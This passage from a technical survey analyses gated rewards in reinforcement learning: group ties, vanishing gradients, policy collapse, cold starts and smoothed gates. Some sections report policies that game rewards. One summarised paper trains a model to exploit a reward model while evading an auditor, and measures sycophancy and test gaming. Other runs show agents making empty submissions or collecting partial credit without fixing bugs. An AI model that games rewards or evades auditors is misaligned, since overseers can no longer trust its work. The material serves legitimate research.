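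Ties waste samples, but they don't shrink the average update as much as their frequency suggests. If GRPO only subtracted the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, its expected update would be (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the pass rate p, whatever the value of p. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 2%, that is seven-eighths of the gradient, all of it from the 15% of groups that don't tie. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the multiple to about 2.6 at a pass rate of 2% and 1.9 at 50%. This gives hard prompts somewhat more weight, but the expected update is still small when the gradient of p is close to zero.

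Ties are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewards tied in 58.77% of 16,882 recorded steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. As a model improves, fewer groups all fail but more all pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this kind of training, recommends logging the share of tied groups from the first step, because other measures can look healthy after learning has stopped. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share reached 85% at the worst point of training.

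Groups can tie often even when the average pass rate is moderate. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a given average, ties are at least as frequent when pass rates differ between prompts as when they are all the same. For example, if half the prompts always fail and half always pass, the average is 50% but every group ties.

Nie and colleagues measured pass rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using groups of two responses. The estimated rate was 0 on 57.5% of prompts and 1 on another 22.5%. From these estimates they calculated a tie rate of 90%, compared with 56% if every prompt had the average rate. The published figures imply that the remaining prompts had estimated rates very close to one half, as expected with two responses per prompt. If so, only 80% of the pairs actually tied, and the 90% is too high. A training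 log for groups of four provides more direct evidence, with ties in 69% of 800 groups.

Nie and colleagues then replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, giving every pass an advantage of 1 and every failure −1, so that groups whose responses all pass or all fail still produce an update. If all the responses fail, training makes each of them less likely, which on average moves probability towards responses that pass. With groups of four, accuracy averaged 73.8% over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for group-normalised advantages and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, it averaged 85.8% with the fixed reference and 81.7% with group-normalised advantages.

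The improvement from larger groups supports the view that ties were the main problem. The size of the gap with groups of four is harder to explain. Nie and colleagues calculate that the expected gradients at a pass rate of 25% differ by a factor of only 1.4. They attribute the gap to the number of groups that supply a signal. That is plausible over only 200 training steps, but the result comes mainly from one model and one set of fairly easy problems.

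Responses tie less often when a gate has a graded reward behind it than when the reward is pass-or-fail. Under a zeroing gate, passing responses usually earn different graded rewards, so in practice a whole group ties only when every response fails. Under an overriding gate such as the Llama 2 rule, failing responses keep their different gating scores, so exact ties are rare among both passing and failing responses.

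### Reward variance and vanishing gradients

The link between low reward variance and weak gradients is more general than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any prompt x,

$$\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}\big[R(x,y)\big]^{2/3},$$

where V(x) is the expected reward, L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's raw outputs react to its parameters. The standard deviation is over the policy's own responses. If they all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when a much better response exists.

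For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), so the bound at a pass rate of 2% is 43% of the bound at 50%. The actual gradient can fall much faster. In the example with normal noise, it falls to 12% of its value at 50%. The theorem guarantees a small gradient when the variance is small, but not a large gradient when the variance is sizeable.

The researchers tested the idea on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward, although their average reward was well below the best possible. Reinforcement learning barely raised the rewards for those prompts. The Adam optimiser didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, which leaves the contribution of low-variance prompts small relative to the others.

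Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs also proved inadequate. Training on good example responses before reinforcement learning worked better, because the gradient of that initial training doesn't vanish under the same conditions. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all prompts.

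In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the theory from a single gradient to the whole course of training. They prove that when the reward variance is low, a small initial gradient can't grow quickly enough to keep the delay short. As the variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. They also prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate model, if the accurate model gives the policy's likely responses rewards that are too similar.

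Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward function. The same cutoff gives a variance of 0.25 for a policy that passes half the time and 0.001 for one that passes once in a thousand attempts, so a weak model may learn almost nothing from a cutoff that works for a strong one. Razin and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that reward variance is different from the variance of gradient estimates. Their time bound assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise is a further problem in addition to the delay the bound describes.

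### Passing responses with negative advantages

Passing the gate doesn't guarantee that training will make a response more likely. Suppose half of the passing responses get a reward of 1, the other half get 0.5, and failing responses get 0. If the pass rate is p, the average reward is 0.75p. When p is above two-thirds, this average exceeds 0.5, so a passing response with a reward of 0.5 is below average.

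| Passes in a group of 8 | Advantage at reward 1 | Advantage at reward 0.5 | Advantage at reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | – |

With two passes, the group's average reward is only 0.19, so even the response worth 0.5 is well above it.

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a technical report on the small Metis-1.6 language models, describes this effect in a real training run. A correct answer got 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, and a wrong answer got 0. In groups of 16, every longer correct answer has a negative advantage once at least 11 answers are correct. More generally, if a share q of correct answers gets 1 and the rest get 1 − λ, the change happens at a pass rate of

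$$p=\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}.$$

The model improved at first. After 40 steps it scored 43.94% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 36.36% on a recent mathematics contest. By step 78, some groups had passed the two-thirds mark, and the scores had fallen to 34.34% and 24.24%. The median length of its science answers also fell, from 1,122 tokens to 676. Vollmer blames the negative advantages. The timing fits that explanation, but no comparison run isolates their effect, and judging by the percentages, the drop in the contest score appears to be only four problems out of 33.

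Vollmer's remedy is to set a correct answer's advantage to zero whenever it is negative. Three later models were trained with this change, but nobody retrained the model that had declined, so the remedy hasn't been tested directly. It also doesn't fully protect longer answers, because probabilities add up to one, and making short correct answers more likely still takes probability from the others.

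The negative advantage is correct, because a policy that maximises expected reward should move away from responses worth 0.5 when its average reward is higher. Under any zeroing gate, a passing response has a negative advantage when its reward is below the pass rate p times the average reward of passing responses. At low pass rates, training therefore favours almost any response that passes, and as the pass rate rises, it increasingly favours those with the highest gated reward. This is harmful if the gated reward is a poor measure of quality, as brevity is on problems that need long reasoning.

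### Methods that do differentiate the reward

Some methods, mostly in robotics, need the slope of the reward. They write an action as a smooth function of the policy's parameters and random noise, then differentiate the reward through the action. This usually gives less noisy estimates than the standard estimator, which *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes as valid for both continuous and discrete variables. But *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that differentiating through the action doesn't work for discontinuous functions.

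*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) demonstrates the failure with a single step function. Every sample lands on a flat part, so the measured slopes and their average are all zero. This estimate has no variance, but it is wrong because the true gradient of the expected reward is positive or negative, depending on the direction of the step.

Replacing the step with a very steep curve removes the bias in theory but not the practical problem. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In the running example with σ = 0.5, suppose a sigmoid makes 99% of its rise within 0.05 of the cutoff. From one unit below the cutoff, about 1% of samples land in that range. About four in five batches of 20 contain no such samples, so their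 gradient estimates are close to zero and show almost no variance. The remaining batches contain a few very large slopes.

A method that relies on whichever estimate appears less noisy will therefore rely on the wrong one. Onoda and colleagues built a test that detects such cases and switches to the standard estimator. The test worked well in controlled problems with discontinuities. But on standard robotics tasks, controlling the variance was enough without the test, so the bias seems to matter less there than the step example suggests.

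Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) has a related weakness. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the long-run reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s (here s is not a gating score). The policy chooses one action per state, and training moves that action in the direction that raises the critic's prediction. Under a step reward, the correct prediction may be flat around the current action. A neural network usually smooths out the step, but its training doesn't ensure that the resulting slopes are accurate.

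Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, show this in a toy task with one state, where an action earns 1 if it is very close to 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The critic that DDPG learned had irregular bumps, with slopes that could push the policy in unhelpful directions. Their alternative adds normal noise w to the action and averages the critic's predictions:

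$$V_\sigma(s)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[Q_\sigma(s,\pi(s)+\sigma w)\big].$$

The critic also learns from targets that average over noisy future actions in the same way. The method updates the policy by weighting each random displacement by the critic's prediction for the displaced action, without using the critic's slope. For a single step of height 1, this gives the gradient φ(d/σ)/σ, the same as for the noisy policy at the start of this section. Na and Lee confirm that the connection holds in general, because their smoothed critic equals the ordinary critic of a policy that adds normal noise to its actions.

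They compared the method with DDPG on seven simulated control tasks, after replacing the usual rewards with ones that change in jumps. In the Ant task, for example, a four-legged robot earns a reward of 50 the first time it passes each of six distance markers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

| Task with jumps in reward | DDPG | With Gaussian smoothing |
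|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 |
| Humanoid | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 |

When the rewards had jumps, smoothing gave a higher average score than DDPG on six of the seven tasks, though the difference on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between runs. With the usual continuous rewards, DDPG did better on five of the seven, and on HalfCheetah it scored 4,276 against 189 for smoothing. The natural comparison would be with a standard method that trains a random policy, since smoothing is closely related to such methods, but the experiments don't include one.

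The amount of smoothing also matters. On the Ant task, performance collapsed with σ at 0.001, and a σ of 0.5 blurred the reward too much. Na and Lee used 0.2 for every task. They prove the error from smoothing shrinks in proportion to σ, but the proof assumes the reward has no jumps. For a single step of height 1, an action exactly at the cutoff has a smoothed value of one half, however small σ is.

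## How training ends up stuck on the failing side

A policy that usually passes a gate can fall below the cutoff in a single update. Recovery is much harder because it depends on passing samples, and the policy now produces few or none. Some policies start training in this position.

### Why falling is easier than recovering

In the running example with a noise of 0.5, a policy whose average score is one unit above the cutoff passes 98% of the time. The best average is 0.83 above the cutoff, so training should lower the average slightly. If an oversized update lowers it by two units instead, the policy ends up one unit below the cutoff and passes 2.3% of the time. About a third of all batches of 50 responses then contain no pass. If the average falls by one more unit, only about one batch in 600 contains a pass.

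Even an exact gradient wouldn't bring this policy back. At one unit below the cutoff, raising the average output adds 0.11 reward per unit from extra passes but loses 0.2 per unit in other reward, so training lowers the average further. The gain and loss are equal at 0.83 below the cutoff, the local minimum described earlier. Training moves the policy away from the cutoff from any point below that, although the policy would earn far more at the optimum. More varied outputs would help, because with a noise of 1 the gain at one unit below the cutoff is 0.24, which exceeds the loss.

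A zeroing gate removes this downward push, because failing responses get zero reward regardless of their other qualities. It also removes any signal from a batch where every response fails.

### Collapse in a repeated auction

Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this kind of failure by training small policies to bid for advertising slots in a simulation. Each episode has five auctions against an opponent who always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A slot is worth 10 to the learner, so a bid of a earns

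$$r(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a<5,\\ 10-a & \text{if } a>5,\end{cases}$$

and a coin toss settles a tie. The payoff jumps from 0 to almost 5 at the winning threshold, then falls by 1 for each further unit. A policy that always bids just above 5 earns close to the maximum of 25 per episode.

The policies' bids initially averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At first they won every auction but paid about as much as the slots were worth, so their reward was close to zero. Lower bids earned more, and training correctly reduced the bids. Because the threshold of 5 was ten standard deviations below the starting average, the early samples contained no losing bids and no sign that the reward would drop. Once the bids were close to 5, an update that was slightly too large could move most of them below the threshold.

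Kumar and colleagues tested two methods. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, weights each action by the total reward that followed it. The actor-critic method replaces that total with the immediate reward plus a critic's prediction of the rest. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds, for 500 updates of 50 episodes each. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reward reached 5 at some point but was below 1 over the last 100 updates.

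| Method | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed early |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at a low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | None ever reached a reward of 1 |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | None collapsed, but learning was slow |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | All improved substantially, then collapsed |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed early |

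REINFORCE had the same outcomes with and without a learned baseline. A single update can be large even at these low learning rates, because the training loss sums over all 250 bids in a batch and leaves rewards unscaled. The slowest actor-critic runs may have avoided collapse only because they hadn't yet reached the most profitable bids, which are closest to the threshold.

### A critic that ranks bids in the wrong order

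To find out why actor-critic runs collapse, Kumar and colleagues repeated one of the runs at 10⁻⁸ and stopped it after 225 updates, near the point where the original run's reward disappeared. They chose a situation where the learner had already won one slot and had two auctions left. For each possible bid, they compared the critic's estimate with the true value, which they found by simulating the final auction 50,000 times under the same policy.

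| Current bid | True value | Value according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Just above 5 | about 15 | about −5 |

The learner pays for a slot immediately but receives the slot's value only at the end of the episode. A losing bid is still worth 10 because of the slot already won. A winning bid just above 5 adds another 10 and costs 5, for a total of 15. The critic predicted almost no future reward in either case, so a winning bid looked like a loss of 5. The policy learns from the advantage

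$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where V is the critic's prediction for a state. The last term is the same for every bid, so subtracting it doesn't correct the order, and training favours bids below the threshold.

The critic's error explains why this policy would have trouble recovering, but it may not explain the collapse itself. The simulated final auction added only about 0.01 to the return, which fits a policy that wins it about three times in 1,000. A critic trained mostly on lost auctions has few examples from which to learn the value of a win, so the error may be partly a result of the collapse. The diagnosis also covers only one situation in one run.

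Other research supports the idea that critics are unreliable at a jump. *CACTO-BIC* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that a network with continuous activation functions can't represent an abrupt change and tends to make larger errors near one. Its method trains another network to predict where the critic's errors are large, and starts more training episodes there.

An inaccurate critic can also help. In a toy task from *The problem with DDPG* (2019), the policy drifted in the wrong direction in half of cases, but learning failed in only 1%. Usually the critic smoothed the jump in reward into a slope that led towards the reward. Sometimes its estimate overshot near the jump, and the resulting slope kept the policy from improving.

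### Four remedies and their limits

The first remedy in the auction study is to start training on the passing side of the threshold. With ordinary random initialisation, 23 of 27 runs earned exactly zero throughout training. Starting at an average bid of 10 solved that problem and required only a rough idea of what a slot was worth, but 16 of the 27 runs in the first table still collapsed later.

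Another remedy is to limit the size of each update. If g_k is the gradient at update k, the learning rate becomes

$$\alpha_k=\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g_k\rVert^2+\eta}},$$

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squared length of the parameter change is then at most ε. With this rule, all 18 REINFORCE runs ended with an average reward of at least 5 after 1,000 updates. But the rule limits the change in parameters and not the change in pass rate, which can be large near a threshold even when the parameters barely move. It also can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

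The third remedy replaces ReLU, the function that produced the original policies' outputs, with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). ReLU turns every negative value into zero and has zero slope there, so an output in that range stops responding to training. Softplus always has a positive slope. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for REINFORCE and 10⁻⁷ for the actor-critic, every run with softplus kept a high reward. But all three actor-critic runs with softplus collapsed at 10⁻⁶, and none reached a reward of 1 within 500 updates at 10⁻⁹. Softplus may therefore have helped mainly by changing how far each update moved the bids.

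A baseline helps while the policy still wins some auctions. A losing episode earns zero reward, so it contributes nothing to a REINFORCE update unless a positive baseline gives its bids a negative advantage. In runs with softplus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the baseline made the reward much steadier. At 10⁻⁴, all runs failed with or without it. Once nearly every episode earns zero, the baseline also approaches zero and no longer pushes the policy away from losing bids.

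These remedies worked much better for REINFORCE than for the actor-critic. The next table shows how many actor-critic runs collapsed within 1,000 updates at each of the three step sizes tested.

| Treatment | Smallest steps | Middle | Largest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded updates | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Bounded updates and softplus | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Softplus, fixed learning rate | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
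| Softplus, Adam optimiser | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The step sizes differ between rows, so the table doesn't show which treatment is best. In each row, collapse was more common at larger step sizes. With both bounded updates and softplus, none of the 18 REINFORCE runs collapsed at the same three settings, which suggests that the critic was a major cause of collapse.

The study is small and doesn't use language models. Its policies have four hidden layers of four units each and face one opponent with a fixed bid. It doesn't test PPO, which discourages large changes in the policy's probabilities. The auction also has no KL penalty, which would pull a failing policy back towards the reference policy even when every sample fails. This helps only if the reference policy passes reasonably often and the penalty is strong enough.

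### When the policy never passes at the start

If the reference policy almost never passes, training begins on the failing side. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a first run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model, so every sample in each group scored zero and the updates had no effect. Verma now samples some groups before training to check that rewards differ within them, and decides in advance when to stop a run whose reward stays at zero.

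A hard gate can cause the same problem even when the developer has added rewards for intermediate steps. Suppose an agent has to fill in and submit a web form. If it gets points for each field, it may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Making those points conditional on submission prevents this. But if no attempt ends in a submission, an agent that fills in every field correctly scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. Verma therefore recommends a hard gate on final success only once the model sometimes succeeds.

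Before that, Verma suggests dividing the reward into parts:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{safety}} - R_{\text{loop}} + g\,(R_{\text{efficiency}} + R_{\text{path}}).$$

The reward always includes the terms for valid tool calls and safe actions, and the penalty for repetition. The gate g applies only to extras such as efficiency and route quality. It opens when the agent succeeds or makes progress that a program has verified, such as correct values in the fields. It can open gradually early in training and become a hard gate later.

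This design conflicts with another of Verma's recommendations, to give no credit for format when the answer is wrong. Verma warns that a model can earn the full format reward while its accuracy stays at zero. Unconditional rewards provide some signal during a cold start, but the policy can collect them without learning the task.

Gating on an easier condition has a similar weakness. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained an agent to fix software bugs and gave it step rewards only if it submitted an actual change to the code. The starting model already did this on about a fifth of tasks. With the gate, the share of tasks on which the agent submitted something rose from 47.6% to 93.8% after 75 updates. Without the gate, it fell to 1.4% after 100 updates.

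The share of bugs fixed stayed at 0.2%, however, and the share of tasks with any change to the code rose only from 19.6% to 22.4%. Most of the new submissions therefore seem to have been empty. An empty submission got a reward of −1, while no submission got −2. The gate kept training stable, but the agent mainly learned to avoid the larger penalty.

### How to get the first passing samples

A common remedy is a supervised warm start, in which the model first trains on example solutions. Razin and colleagues found this effective when rewards barely vary. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and synthesise information, finds that about half of the published systems use a warm start. Their developers report steadier early training and faster learning. The other half skip it, so it isn't always necessary, and how much warm-start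 training is best remains an open question, according to the survey.

Easier tasks can also supply the first passes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at first, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four reinforcement learning methods. Two of the methods score each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, so every step scores zero when that chance stays at zero.

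The model learned the task when half of the training examples were graphs with five branches of five nodes. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Graphs with five very short branches didn't help either, because the model could solve them by lookup. Mixing all the difficulties also worked, so a developer may not need to identify the right one in advance. The experiments cover one model and one artificial task.

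Partial credit works differently from those step scores if it measures progress independently of final success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model failed in all 128 attempts. Training with a reward only for passing every test made no progress. For about 100 steps, the researchers instead rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to the strict reward. For another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

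A flat reward curve is therefore ambiguous. Sun, Cao and colleagues sampled 768 programs per step, so even a pass rate of 0.1% would produce at least one pass in about half of the steps. Verma's run at exactly zero had nothing to learn from, whereas a run with occasional passes may only need more time. Counting passes distinguishes these cases better than the average reward does.

Partial credit also has limits. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all. Verma saw a similar result with a 14-billion-parameter model that repaired software. Credit for actions such as running commands and changing files gave the groups different rewards, but after 146 steps only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The model had learned to take the credited actions without repairing more bugs.

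Verma advises waiting until the model succeeds "sometimes" but doesn't specify a pass rate. For groups of eight, 8% may be a reasonable guide, because about half of the groups then contain at least one pass. A developer could measure the pass rate before adding the gate and, if it is much lower than 8%, continue with partial credit or easier tasks.

The favourable hard-gate result in *H²R* fits this advice. The starting model already solved about 18% of the problems without help, and during training it received worked solutions to the earlier parts of each problem. The experiment shows that a hard gate can work when passes are fairly common, but it doesn't test a model that starts with no passes.

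## Smoothing the gate with a sigmoid or a product

A hard gate gives zero reward both to a response that barely fails and to one that fails completely. A soft gate gives more reward to the response that barely fails, which can give a failing policy a signal about where the cutoff lies. But failing responses then earn some reward, and collecting it may be easier to learn than passing.

### A step with a width

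A sigmoid gate multiplies the gated reward by an S-shaped curve,

$$G(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\tau)/T}}.$$

The width T sets how gradually the gate opens. The gate is 12% open at 2T below the cutoff, half open at the cutoff, and 88% open at 2T above it. Its slope is G(1 − G)/T, which is steepest at the cutoff, where it equals 1/(4T).

As T shrinks, the curve approaches a hard step at every score except the cutoff, where it stays at one half. In *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, Levy and Ermon (2018) use such curves to replace rewards that are 1 inside a target region and 0 outside it. They prove that some sequence of smooth rewards has optimal policies that earn, in the limit, as much as the best policy under the original reward. The theorem does not bound the error at any particular width.

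The running example shows how large the error can be. Passing is worth V = 1, each unit of gating score costs c = 0.2, and the policy starts one unit below the cutoff. With a sigmoid gate and no noise, the payoff is V·G(s) − c(s − s₀), and at the optimum

$$G(1-G)=\frac{cT}{V}.$$

The left-hand side is never more than 1/4. When the right-hand side is below that limit, the equation has two solutions, at equal distances on either side of the cutoff. The upper one is the optimum and the lower one is a local minimum.

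| Width T | Optimum above the cutoff | Gate value at the optimum | Gate value at the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard gate) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.98 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 1.25 | none | – | 0.31 |

The optimum moves away from the cutoff as the gate widens, reaches 1.12 at a width of about 0.73, and then moves back. From a width of about 1.2, the policy does slightly better by staying where it started and collecting the partial credit that the gate gives below the cutoff. The optimum disappears at a width of 1.25, when cT/V reaches 1/4.

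Smoothing therefore moves the pile-up without removing the incentive that causes it. It also spreads the pile-up over a range of scores if the reward lost elsewhere for each unit of gating score varies between prompts. Under a hard gate without noise, the optimum is the cutoff itself whether that loss is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. With a smoothed gate of width 0.5, the optimum is 1.44, 1.03 or 0.48 above the cutoff, respectively.

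The local minimum determines whether a policy can get there. With a sigmoid width of 0.5, the minimum is 1.03 below the cutoff, just below the starting point. At the start, raising the score adds reward at a rate of 0.21 per unit and subtracts 0.20, so the policy begins to climb slowly. With a width of 0.1, the minimum is only 0.39 below the cutoff and the starting policy gets almost no signal, so a narrow sigmoid has nearly the same cold-start problem as a hard gate.

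A KL penalty makes the leaked credit more harmful. In the earlier example with β at one third, the reference policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and the cutoff is 1.5. A hard gate with a flat reward raises the pass rate from 6.7% to 59%. A sigmoid gate of width 0.1 raises it to 51%, and one of width 0.5 to only 30%. Near misses, which score up to half a unit below the cutoff, make up 9% of the reference policy's responses. The hard gate reduces them to 4%, but the sigmoid of width 0.5 increases them to 15%, because it rewards them more than the many responses that score lower.

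### Noisy scores and random cutoffs

A hard gate can behave like a soft one on average. If the developer draws a new cutoff for each response from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, centred on τ and has scale T, a response with score s passes with probability exactly G(s). Adding logistic noise of the same scale to the score and keeping the cutoff fixed at τ gives the same probability. A scale of 0.5 gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.9. Normal noise produces nearly the same curve, which is why the safety margins calculated earlier for a noisy score resemble those in the table above.

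Only randomness that differs from one grading to the next has this effect. If a reward model always gives the same response the same score, any errors it makes are consistent, and a policy can learn which ones earn reward.

The distribution of the random cutoff determines where scores collect. If the developer draws the cutoff uniformly from half a unit below τ to half a unit above it, the expected reward rises by 1 per unit of score within that range and is flat outside it. This replaces the notch with two kinks, one at each end of the range, and in the running example the policy does best at the upper one, so scores pile up there. To remove the incentive to climb, the range would have to be more than five units wide, so that each unit of score adds less than the 0.2 the policy gives up to gain it.

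A random hard gate and a sigmoid gate give the same average reward, but the random gate's rewards vary more. At a given score, the sigmoid always gives G, whereas the random gate gives 1 with probability G and 0 otherwise, which adds a variance of G(1 − G). If a policy's scores average one unit below the cutoff with a noise of 0.5, and T is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.16 under both gates, but the variance of the reward is 0.016 with the sigmoid and 0.13 with the random gate.

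Estimating the gradient to within half its own size, the standard used earlier, takes 11 responses with the sigmoid, 48 with the random cutoff, and 168 with a fixed hard gate. Random cutoffs help a failing policy because some are low enough for it to pass, but the sigmoid provides the same help with less noise.

Drawing a separate cutoff for each response can also reverse their order. If one response scores 0.2 above τ and another 0.2 below it, there is a 16% chance that the worse one passes and the better one fails. Using one randomly drawn cutoff for the whole group avoids this and leaves each response's expected reward unchanged.

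When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO, a sigmoid gate can produce a full-strength update from a group of failures, however small their rewards. For example, if a group's two responses score 2 and 1.5 units below the cutoff, a hard gate gives both zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A sigmoid of width 0.5 gives them 0.018 and 0.047, and after normalisation their advantages are the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. Whether this helps depends on how the failures with higher rewards differ from the others.

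### Multiplying by an auditor's confidence

Some product gates use a probability that a classifier has already estimated, so there is no cutoff to smooth. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train such a classifier, the auditor, to read a reward model's internal activations. It estimates the probability A that a response is good rather than merely exploiting the reward model's errors. Its examples of exploitation come from a second language model, which learns to earn high rewards while evading the auditor. The policy then trains on

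$$R_{\text{gated}} = R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets the severity. At γ = 2, a response with a confidence of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with 0.2 keeps 4%.

With Llama-3.1-8B, PPO without the gate produced sycophantic answers (ones that give way to a user who disagrees) in 67.6% of test cases. The gate reduced this to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning, while helpfulness barely changed. In a programming task, the share of solutions that gamed the tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. The best severity was 2 for sycophancy and for excessive length, and 3 for gaming tests. Higher values reduced exploitation further but also lowered the rewards of good responses.

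These results support gating, but they don't show that the gate must be soft. At the best severity for sycophancy, genuine responses kept 81.8% of their reward and exploits kept 6.1%. Beigi and colleagues also report that the auditor misclassified 6.8% of one of these groups and 8.6% of the other. If those error rates come from a single confidence threshold, a hard gate at that threshold would have kept at least 91% of the genuine responses and at most 9% of the exploits. For gaming tests, the same calculation gives at least 94% of genuine responses and at most 6% of exploits, which is better than the soft gate's 80.5% and 7.3%.

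The power gate does change the policy's incentives near any such threshold. Raising the auditor's confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the share of reward kept from 64% to 81%, so the policy still gains by moving past a borderline value. The same incentive keeps pushing it toward responses that the auditor wrongly trusts. The auditor stays fixed during this stage, so it can't adapt if the policy finds some.

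Any product gate also needs the reward it multiplies to be non-negative. If a reward model gives a suspicious response −2 and the gate multiplies this by 0.04, the response receives −0.08, more than a trusted response with the same score would get.

### A geometric mean over several conditions

A developer may want a response to meet several conditions at once. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, face this problem with a model that answers search queries on the social platform RedNote. They separate "bottom-line" scores, such as factual grounding and valid format, from scores for usefulness. The reward is the product of a gate B and the weighted average U of the usefulness scores. With m bottom-line scores s₁ to s_m, each between 0 and 1, the gate is

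$$B_\delta=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}.$$

This is a geometric mean with a small constant δ, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.01. Without δ, a single zero would make the whole reward zero, and tiny differences near zero would have very large effects. For example, with six scores, five of them perfect, raising the last from 0 to 0.01 would raise the gate from 0 to 0.46. With δ, the same change raises it from 0.46 to 0.52. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope of log B in any one score is at most 1/(mδ).

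The drawback is that a response still keeps 46% of its reward when it completely fails one of six conditions. It would keep 21% with three conditions and 60% with nine, so the gate penalizes a single failure less as the developer adds conditions. Wu and colleagues test six quality and accuracy dimensions in this layer, in addition to format.

Above the failing range, the product allows trade-offs that a strict priority would forbid. With six conditions, lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the gate by about 0.9%, so a 1% gain in usefulness more than offsets the loss. The formula therefore does not fully support Wu and colleagues' claim that pursuing usefulness never compromises reliability.

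The gate worked better than a weighted sum of the same scores. The average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.984 with the gate and 0.971 with the sum, and the scores for use of evidence were 0.709 and 0.586. Basic answer quality was slightly lower with the gate, at 0.988 against 0.991. The system that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so the comparison favours whichever method optimises that reward best. However, human experts also preferred the gated model's answers. The experiments don't include a hard gate.

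### Whether the reward has to be differentiable

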